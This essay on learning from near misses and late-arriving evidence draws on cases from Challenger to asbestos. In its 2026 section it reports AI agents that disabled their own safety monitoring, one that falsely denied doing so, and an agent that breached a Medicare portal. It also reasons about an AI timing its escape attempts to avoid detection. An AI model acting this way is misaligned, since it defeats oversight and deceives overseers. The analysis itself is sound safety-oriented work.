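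The programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. American commercial reactors had one severe accident in that time, at Three Mile Island. From the precursors, the study estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 220 to 590 years of reactor operation. The nuclear industry's own safety institute thought this much too pessimistic. They could disagree because the second factor in the formula comes largely from models. These models leave out any path to severe core damage that analysts have not imagined, so events on that path add nothing to the estimate, however often they occur.

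Near misses can show which nuclear plants are getting worse. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols used a related official count of "significant events", such as unexpected plant responses and damage to important safety equipment. The worst tenth of American plants averaged 2.7 a year and the best group 0.23. Among 74 plants in the early 1980s, low profits tended to precede a higher number of events, although the sample was small for the number of variables. They also record that a plant in Switzerland had gone through the same sequence as Davis-Besse, giving another warning that was overlooked before Three Mile Island.

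Counting near misses can mislead if no one checks the causal path. Marcus and Nichols cite a well-known estimate from factory work that there are 300 incidents without injury and 29 with minor injuries for each serious one. Fewer small accidents do not necessarily mean fewer large ones, though managers may assume so from this ratio. For example, a restaurant that halves its number of cut fingers does not make a gas explosion any less likely.

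Even when near misses and accidents have the same causes, statistics may not show the link. Flight Safety Foundation's *Risk Indicators and Their Link* (1991) reports that two official American inquiries found little correlation between incidents and accidents in aviation. One possible reason is that airlines repaired the faults that the incidents revealed. If every near miss led to a perfect repair, near misses would not predict accidents at all, because the repairs would prevent the accidents that those faults could have caused.

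### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. Engineers could check this assumption because ships recovered the boosters from the sea. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings.

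By the end of 1985, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged the rubber rings sealing the joints of the space shuttle's boosters. On one flight the gas had burned past the first ring of a joint and reached the second. An engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned in writing that the result could be a catastrophe, but the shuttle had come back every time. When gas burned a third of the way through a ring on one flight, NASA described the remainder as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, argued that there was no safety factor, since the designers had expected no erosion and did not understand why it varied.

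On the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), that of the coldest previous launch. Damage on that flight was among the worst they had seen, but a warm-weather flight had also been damaged, so the flights with damage showed no clear link to temperature. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged in three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and in all four at 63°F or below. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to the data available before the launch and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. The near misses contained a usable warning, but seeing it required comparing them with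 the uneventful flights.

Marcus and Nichols point to cuts in safety spending, including a reduction in quality control staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center from 615 to 88. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a less obvious cause, which she named the "normalization of deviance". Each time damage appeared, engineers acknowledged a higher risk, reviewed the evidence, and concluded through the official procedure that the risk was acceptable. After the shuttle flew, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. In Vaughan's account, most of those involved were following the rules and believed the joint was safe, which makes the problem harder to prevent than deliberate recklessness. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling insulating foam as a maintenance matter.

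### How people read near misses and rare losses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this tendency in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

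In their later experiments, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Those who learned that a rover had come through unharmed on earlier occasions chose to drive on more often than the others. They knew the odds of damage but felt that the danger was smaller.

Relaxing a little can be reasonable when the odds are unknown. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that each storm has a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the rover. After one safe crossing, Bayes's rule raises the probability that the chance is 10% from 50% to 60%, and the average risk falls from 25% to 22%, which is still high. The crossing also confirms that storms occur, which is a reason to fit better wheels. Real organisations may respond similarly. From 1990 to 2007, American airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious dangers, but not after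 near misses that gave no clear warning.

People can also underestimate a danger because they have never experienced it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004), 100 students faced the same six choices between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the odds. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each one paid, before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, so the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons.

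Small samples explain much of the gap. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, or seven or eight times per button. If a gamble has a 10% chance of loss, seven draws will include no losses 48% of the time. The students also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. They undervalued rare large gains too, so they were not simply more willing to take risks. Only 20% of the button-pressers chose a 10% chance of winning 32 points over a certain 3, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

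Seeing a rare loss doesn't always correct a person's judgment of the risk. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a theory in which people choose whatever worked best on the most similar past occasions. In one example, a person making the 64th choice in a series with rare losses can draw on about 44 similar occasions if the last few choices went well. Just after a loss, fewer than five past occasions are similar, and probably none of them ended in another loss, so the person may still underweight the chance of one. Pooled records help with this too, because they add other people's accidents to the few similar cases one person has.

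### AI incidents in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Nineteen cases provide more evidence than one or none, but like the reports to NASA, they come from whoever decided to submit them, here the company that built the agents. Outsiders can't calculate a rate or tell whether the next version is safer without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents OpenAI left out.

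Near misses are more useful when they are described in detail. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. These incidents matter even if they caused no harm. An agent that escapes monitoring has removed a safeguard against its next mistake, and the false denial made asking the agent unreliable as a second safeguard. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. NASA also had no explanation for the O-ring damage it saw on the space shuttle, and it kept flying.

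In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgments can be right, and the lesson for other agencies depends on why the effects were minor. If the portal's security limited what the agent could reach, other agencies can copy that security. If the agent just happened not to do anything worse, the next breach may do more harm. The operators of other government portals could not start looking into this for three months, much as pilots at other airlines had not heard of the near miss before Flight 514.

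Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI. Independent databases collect cases, but they lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from them. Wei and Heim recommend gathering reports from many kinds of people, because users, companies and victims each see a different part of an AI failure. Their model is pesticide incident reporting, to which farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all contribute. In an episode like the Medicare breach, a duty to notify the victim quickly would have helped more than a voluntary channel. A confidential channel outside OpenAI might be more useful for the false denial, which perhaps only the company's own staff could have noticed.

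### Whether warning shots will come

People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether smaller disasters, which they call warning shots, will come first and prompt a response. Optimists argue that weaker systems come before stronger ones, so an AI that tries to escape human control and is bad at it should fail many times where people can see. Someone would catch it, the danger would become obvious, and governments would act. The crash of Flight 514 did lead to a national reporting system within 16 months.

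*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 web page from If Anyone Builds It, is much more sceptical. It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone. They recall that around 2010 people said the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 researchers had seen both in experiments, and they think most people responded with indifference. Each sign came in its least alarming form, as a rare event in a contrived test, and each made the next one less newsworthy.

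Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a serious disaster. An AI clumsy enough to leave survivors would probably be well short of superintelligence, so developers could blame the disaster on that system's particular fault. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the COVID pandemic, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

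They also argue that AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to its cause, and so train the behaviour away without learning what produced it. OpenAI's failure to explain why its agents weakened their own monitoring fits this description. NASA's engineers, by contrast, understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. These included damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and an atmosphere of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

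The events of 2026 have made indifference to warnings harder to defend, and some people have acted on them. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after it misbehaved, and the Australian government was planning tougher rules within months of the Medicare breach. But the responses so far have dealt mainly with particular agents, companies or breaches, and they do not show whether governments would stop a whole line of development.

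Whether more serious warnings come depends partly on when an AI chooses to act. Suppose each attempt to escape control has an independent 1% chance of success. On average, 99 failures will precede the first success. But if an AI waits until it has a 90% chance of success, nine times out of ten its first attempt will succeed and there will be no warning. The agents caught in 2026 did not wait, which is encouraging about those agents. A more capable agent that understood the value of waiting would be more dangerous, even though its record would show fewer failed attempts.

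### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the geological record therefore understates the risk of such catastrophes, because people can only exist on a planet where no past disaster ended their ancestral line.

They start with a single possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, which has probability P of happening in some past period. If it happens, the people or their ancestors survive with probability Q. Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and life survives on 50 of those. Observers exist on these 50 and on the 500 planets with no eruption, so the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

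PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

The true probability is 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and if nobody can survive it, no observer will ever find one in the past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe them out. Evidence from beyond Earth is less affected, because astronomers can count nearby stars and asteroids directly, and those counts do not depend on Earth having survived.

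The arithmetic correctly shows what survivors would see if P were known, but *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that people usually face the reverse problem of estimating P from what they see. They also know that life has survived for a very long time, which would be unlikely if deadly eruptions were frequent.

Suppose a world has had one eruption in 11 equal periods, and life survived it. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and life survives each eruption with probability 0.1. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.55^11, or about 0.14%, under the higher rate and about 39% under the lower rate, so survival is about 280 times as likely under the lower rate. Among worlds where life survives, a single eruption is about 4 times as likely under the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Taken together, survival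 and a single eruption are about 72 times as likely under the lower rate.

The general result is short. If there were k eruptions in n periods and life survived them all, the probability of that record, for a given eruption rate p and survival chance q, is proportional to

p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) q^k.

The last term does not depend on p, so it drops out when we compare eruption rates. The rest is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin from k heads in n tosses, and over a long enough record the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues give essentially the same expression when they extend their model to a series of disasters.

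It is disputed whether survival counts as evidence, since nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas compares this with a researcher who finds ten people aged over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little evidence about the diet because she looked for people who had lived that long. If she had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, it would be strong evidence. The dispute is about which of these groups Earth resembles.

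Thomas argues for the second by imagining a historian on Mars whose existence never depended on Earth's eruptions. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so when she learns that it has not, she can plainly treat this as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A historian on Earth has the same facts about the planet's past, and Thomas sees no reason why this historian's estimate should change when he learns that he is the one on Earth. Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on contested views about how people should reason from facts about who and where they are. Someone who thinks of Earth as chosen from the planets that happened to produce observers will not find the comparison with Mars decisive.

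Thomas has the stronger case. The 9% figure describes survivors of a hazard whose size is known, and using it to correct an estimate of a hazard leaves out the most informative thing the survivors know. The choice of method can also matter less than the dramatic statements suggest. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow when estimating the risk that a process called vacuum decay would destroy Earth and everything near it. Using the date of Earth's formation, they concluded with 95% confidence that such an event typically takes at least 2.5 billion years to occur. Thomas counts the whole period without one as evidence and gets 4.5 billion years.

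On either view, the absence of past disasters is evidence only about hazards that were present throughout the record, such as supervolcanoes and asteroids. Particle accelerators are new, but cosmic rays have struck Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years at higher energies than accelerators reach, and physicists have used this to argue that accelerators are safe. Ćirković and colleagues reject the argument because nobody would have been here to observe the outcome if the collisions had destroyed Earth. If Thomas is right, that objection fails, and the safety argument depends on whether collisions in accelerators are similar enough to those in nature.

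## Slow harms and signals that arrive late

While a slow harm stays hidden, the product looks safe and more people start using it. The number who start before the first illnesses appear depends on how long they take to develop and how fast use is growing.

### How use outruns the evidence

Suppose that each user meets the hazard once, in the year they first use the product, and that anyone it harms falls ill exactly L years later. The number of new users grows by a factor of g each year. By the time the first year's group falls ill, the number of people who have used the product, for each member of that group, is

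1 + g + g² + … + g^L = (g^(L + 1) − 1) / (g − 1).

If the number of new users doubles each year and the latency is ten years, this comes to 2^11 − 1, or 2,047. The table gives the result for other combinations.

| Yearly growth in new users | 5-year latency | 10-year latency | 20-year latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 10% | 8 | 19 | 64 |
| 50% | 21 | 171 | about 10,000 |
| 100% | 63 | 2,047 | about 2.1 million |

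With steady use, doubling the latency roughly doubles the number of people. With 50% annual growth, increasing the latency from ten years to twenty multiplies the number by nearly sixty. The last figure in the table is an extreme case, because a product that began with more than about 4,000 users would run out of people before it could double for that long.

Stopping at once does not undo the harm from past use. Say the product had 1,000 users in its first year and harms one user in a hundred. In year ten, ten people fall ill, and the government bans the product the same day. Two million people have already used it, so about 20,000 more will fall ill. New cases will keep doubling every year for another ten years, from 10 a year to more than 10,000, and anyone who judges the ban by the number of new patients will think it has failed. Half of the users joined in the final year, so a ban one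 year earlier would have halved the total.

Latencies vary, so some people fall ill early. Their cases are a useful warning, but when use is growing fast, they can make the harm look rarer and quicker to appear than it is. Most users will have started recently, so the first cases are mainly those with short latencies.

### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred products from it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust, whose particles were jagged like glass under a microscope, was injuring workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a patient of 33 who said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Nobody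 checked what had happened to the other nine. Murray told a government inquiry about the patient in 1906, but added that factories were now more careful about dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

British officials did not study asbestos workers' health until the late 1920s. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. The 66% figure was probably too low, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. The asbestos rules that followed in 1931 were the first in the world, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. The rules did not protect insulation workers, who handled the finished product and often breathed more dust.

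Asbestosis was also the quickest of the diseases to appear. Lung cancer appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first contact with the dust, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Months of contact also seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases, all but two in people who had been around asbestos, some of whom had played on mine waste as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Two years later a medical student began working at a London hospital where damaged pipes were shedding asbestos into the tunnels. He became a surgeon and died of mesothelioma at 47.

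European asbestos imports did not peak until the mid-1970s, and Britain banned asbestos completely only in 1998, a century after Deane's report. A 1999 forecast put future mesothelioma cases in the European Union at about 250,000 over 35 years. In the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993, the government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of them. On those figures, more than a third of the victims would have fallen ill even if the country had acted as soon as the evidence on mesothelioma was widely accepted.

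Gee and Greenberg give several reasons for the delay, including companies that tried to suppress findings and workers who needed the jobs. Another reason, which they call the "latency lacuna", would have caused delay even with honest employers. Factories gradually reduced their dust. By the time evidence arrived about the conditions of 1930, managers could truthfully say that conditions had improved, and nobody could show that the new level was dangerous until another 20 to 40 years had passed. Murray had already argued in 1906 that conditions had improved. At a conference in 1964, researchers suggested that one British factory might have eliminated the danger. Workers in the 1980s also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, a group that excluded anyone the dust had killed.

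### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone estrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1940 to prevent miscarriage. Studies in the 1950s found that it did not work. Prescriptions declined but continued until 1971, when researchers linked the drug to a rare cancer of the cervix and vagina in a small group of young women whose mothers had taken it. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, an estimated 5 to 10 million American mothers and children had been exposed to the drug by then. The US Food and Drug Administration soon warned doctors not to give it to pregnant women. European doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women until 1978.

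Nobody knew about the cancer because it took years to appear, but that delay doesn't explain why women were still taking the drug in the 1960s, when early evidence had already shown that it didn't work. If doctors had stopped prescribing it when that evidence appeared, because a treatment with no benefit doesn't justify even the possibility of later harm, they would have prevented many of the later cancers without knowing about the risk.

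The cancer affected only about one in 1,000 of the daughters, but it revealed the drug's harm because it was about forty times as common among them as among other women, who hardly ever get it. DES did far more damage in ways that were harder to spot. By the age of 45, 33% of the daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had given birth prematurely, compared with 18%. For each daughter with the cancer, there were about 180 additional cases of infertility, but infertility is common enough that no doctor would suspect a pill the patient's mother took decades ago.

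Some effects are still uncertain. Two American studies found that the daughters had about twice the usual risk of breast cancer after 40, but a later follow-up found that the difference had shrunk, and a European study found no difference. The youngest daughters were born in 1972, so they did not turn 40 until 2012.

### Why causes become harder to trace

If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by forty, it accounts for 39 out of 40 cases among exposed people. If it only doubles the risk, half of the exposed people who fall ill would have done so anyway, and often no test can tell which half. Long latency makes this worse because it gives other causes time to act. In 1938, when lung cancer was much less common, German authorities accepted that asbestos caused it. After the war, British researchers had to separate the effect of asbestos from that of smoking, which was causing more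 and more lung cancer. Asbestos and smoking also act together. In a study that Gee and Greenberg cite, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 5 and smoking alone by 10, but the combination multiplied it by more than 50, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the cancer of a particular smoker who was exposed to asbestos.

Records also disappear when doctors retire and clinics close, and the National Cancer Institute warns that in most cases it may be impossible to confirm whether a woman took DES. Poor records can make a harm much harder to detect. For example, if half of a population had an exposure that raises the risk of an illness from 1% to 2%, researchers with perfect records would compare 2% with 1%. If 40% of each group were recorded in the wrong one, they would compare 1.6% with 1.4%. The difference would be a fifth of its true size, and they would need about 25 times as many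 people to detect it.

### Early indicators

Researchers can avoid waiting for the final outcome by measuring something that changes sooner. In medicine, this measure is called a surrogate endpoint. Researchers running a trial might count tumors that shrink instead of patients who survive, or measure cholesterol instead of counting heart attacks.

The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People with these irregular beats are almost four times as likely to die of heart complications, so doctors expected suppressing them after a heart attack to save lives. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. The FDA approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them (Fleming and DeMets, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, 1996), although nobody had yet tested whether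 the patients lived longer.

The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths among heart attack survivors. The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave each one either a drug or a placebo. The treatment therefore worked in all of these patients when judged by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed an increased risk of death with moricizine as well. They could not explain how the drugs increased deaths.

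These deaths came within months, yet doctors had not detected the harm in ordinary practice. A doctor with twenty such patients would have expected one or two deaths in ten months with the drug, instead of none or one without it. The doctor would also have had little reason to suspect the drug, because patients who have had a heart attack often die of heart trouble and the drug was visibly steadying their heartbeats.

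A surrogate can predict who will fall ill and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. Putting ice on a thermometer lowers the reading without helping the patient. Fleming and DeMets explain that a valid surrogate has to capture the treatment's full net effect on the final outcome. It fails if the disease also does damage by other routes, or if the treatment has effects unrelated to the disease. They consider the second problem even more likely. Cholesterol was a bad surrogate for many early drugs and other treatments that lowered it. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by an average of 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Cholesterol was a good surrogate for a later drug, simvastatin, which cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

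More than half of drug approvals in the United States and Europe now rest on surrogates, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, a paper on kidney disease. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogates were later shown to extend patients' lives. The rest did not necessarily fail, since some may have had no adequate follow-up. The case for surrogates is strongest when patients have no other treatment and would die waiting for a full trial, as with the first AIDS drugs.

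For slow harms, surrogates such as animal experiments are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. Experiments on rats in 1911 gave reasonable grounds for suspecting that asbestos dust was harmful, without anyone having to follow workers for forty years. But if the rats had stayed healthy, that would have been weak evidence that workers were safe, because the dust might harm people in a way the experiment could not detect.

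### Acting on what arrives late

Collingridge observed that change is easiest before anyone can see the need for it, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. People first lack the information to act, and later lack the power. By the time the effects of a harmful building material are plain, builders have put it into millions of walls, towns depend on the factories that make it, and companies have the money to resist change.

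Asbestos fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Deane wrote her report when the industry was less than twenty years old, and Gee and Greenberg point out that the long-term health surveys her warning called for were possible at the time. How long a society stays ignorant of a harm depends partly on whether anyone pays to investigate it. In 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it would be "ludicrous to outlaw" asbestos in all circumstances, and by then the material did have real benefits, including protection from fire. Yet some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s. Substitutes spread slowly, partly because asbestos was cheap and asbestos cartels worked against them.

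Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suggests treating safety as something institutions can supply too much or too little of. In *Which Future?* (2026), he argues that markets supply it well when failures harm customers immediately and visibly, as when an aircraft crashes. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties or on everyone, as with air pollution.

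Delay makes future harms count for less in ordinary accounting. A company that discounts future costs at 7% a year will value a £1 million compensation bill due in forty years at about £67,000 today. It may also expect somebody else to pay. Turner Brothers, a large British asbestos firm, made its highest profits in 1965, at almost £9 million a year. In 1994 it arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. By then, many of the shareholders who had benefited from those profits must have sold their shares or died.

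Markets did respond early on one occasion. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. Later insurers forgot the lesson, and in the early 1990s American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos, nearly bankrupted Lloyd's of London. Governments have the same problem. The British government rarely used its power to enforce its own rules, and Gee and Greenberg observe that most politicians work to the same short timescales as the industries they regulate.

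Nielsen expects AI to cause both kinds of harm. Microsoft's chatbot Tay publicly embarrassed the company when it began posting racist messages in 2016, and he thinks this encouraged other companies to develop ways of preventing such behaviour. He doubts companies will have the same incentive to prevent harms that stay hidden for years or arise from the combined progress of many firms. He seems right about incentives, but his argument leaves open how large such harms will be.

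### Chatbots that change before the results arrive

Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, may have immediate benefits and harms that appear later. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness, and other work suggesting that long-term use can deepen the isolation that led people to the chatbot. If both findings are right, feeling better after a conversation is a poor proxy for well-being a year later, because the chatbot relieves loneliness at first but can add to it by taking up time that the user might have spent with people.

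Most experiments on companion chatbots are too short to settle whether they cause harm slowly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), whose own experiment lasted three weeks, reports that earlier ones ran for three to five weeks. Not all of the results point to harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

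In one of the longest studies so far, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters. They surveyed 439 of them again an average of twelve months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use them more for companionship, whatever their original reason for trying them. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

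The effects were small. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later, through continued use. The direction of cause is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the first survey, but they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being all in the second. Someone who lost friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot as a result. Heavy users were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not correct for differences they had not measured.

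The researchers had no access to Character.AI's internal records, so they could not tell whether the company had changed its models or rules during the year-long study. The problem would be much worse in a ten-year study, because its results would describe software that nobody had used for most of a decade. Developers could reply that the new version was better, as asbestos manufacturers did about dust, and they might be right. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording which version each person used and by concentrating on features that persist across versions, such as a companion that is always available and rarely disagrees.

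Researchers may also lack a good comparison group. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. If this use affects how people form relationships in their twenties, there will be few non-users of the same age to compare them with, and those few are likely to differ in other ways.

### Gradual disempowerment

Asbestos and DES harmed individual people, whom doctors could eventually count. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slow harm to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future through many small steps, without any sudden breakthrough in AI or any AI system trying to seize power.

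The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that refuses orders. If AI does more of this work, each institution depends less on human cooperation. Competition pushes institutions to automate further, since a firm that keeps slower human managers may lose to one that doesn't. The changes can also reinforce each other. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them, and they can then press for rules that favour more automation.

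Each step may be useful at the time. A tax office that automates its appeals may well give faster and fairer answers. This makes it hard to say when the harm began, and there is no distinctive sign of it like the rare cancer that asbestos causes. Asbestos also left voters and courts able to ban it, though they were slow to do so. In this scenario, people become less able to correct the mistake as evidence of it builds up.

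*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, made in both this scenario and a similar one, that AI continues to progress without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending. Building advanced AI takes power stations, chip factories, investors and political consent, and a society whose institutions were failing might not be able to provide them. People would also keep a good deal of influence for years while they were losing it, and workers who lose their jobs can vote. Capable AI advisers might help them see what was happening.

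Recognizing the problem may not be enough, because competition can trap even people who understand it. A manager who knows that automation weakens workers in general may still automate to keep the firm in business. Pressure in this direction is therefore plausible, but it is much less certain that weaker influence would lead to a permanent loss of control. That depends on whether governments could coordinate before they lost the means to do so, and there is no earlier case from which to estimate this.

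Researchers could look for early indicators, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. Both would be surrogates for the harm itself. The wage share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and officials may rarely overrule a system because it is usually right.

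## Evidence about failures that have never happened

An unprecedented failure has no past cases to count, so people estimate its likelihood from scientific theory, risk calculations, deliberate tests and expert forecasts. All of these can be wrong, and they differ in how easily someone can find the mistake before the failure happens.

### New outcomes and new mechanisms

Some failures are new only because familiar causes have never combined in that way before, while others have a cause nobody knew about. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein approaches the problem through probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the ways an accident could happen and estimate the odds of each. He uses "unexampled event" in three senses. It can be a challenge nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001; a combination of seemingly unrelated events and practices,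 as at Three Mile Island; or something people have imagined but think too improbable to deserve attention because it has no precedent.

Even the September 11 attacks combined kinds of events that had happened before, namely hijackings, air crashes and building fires. When the mechanisms are known, engineers can look for dangerous combinations. Suppose a plant has 100 unusual conditions, each present 0.1% of the time and independent of the others. Any particular three of them will coincide for about one second in 32 years, so operators will probably never see what happens when they do. Testers could not easily try all 161,700 sets of three, but they could create each of the 4,950 pairs.

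Testing pairs of rare conditions may be enough to find many of these faults. Epstein describes a study by the reliability engineer Herbert Hecht in which every program that failed under three rare conditions also failed under two, though perhaps less severely. Three-quarters of those that failed under two also failed under one. Hecht also found that the failures left in well-tested software come mostly from rare conditions and tend to be severe. Epstein believes this holds for chemical plants and nuclear reactors too, but he bases this on experience and offers no comparable data.

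None of this helps if the list of conditions leaves out the real cause. Epstein complains that risk models of nuclear plants have grown too large for anyone to review, yet still start from disturbances engineers already know about.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed close to ideal industrial chemicals because they were stable and non-toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foams. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that the atmosphere still held nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced. They wanted to use the gases to trace the movement of air, and wrote that the presence of these gases posed "no conceivable hazard" (quoted in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*).

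A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to CFCs, which nothing near the ground could break down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1995) set out their reasoning when it awarded them and Paul Crutzen a Nobel Prize. CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. There the light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then break down more ozone. Molina and Rowland calculated that if people kept using CFCs at the same rate, the ozone layer would lose many per cent of its ozone within decades.

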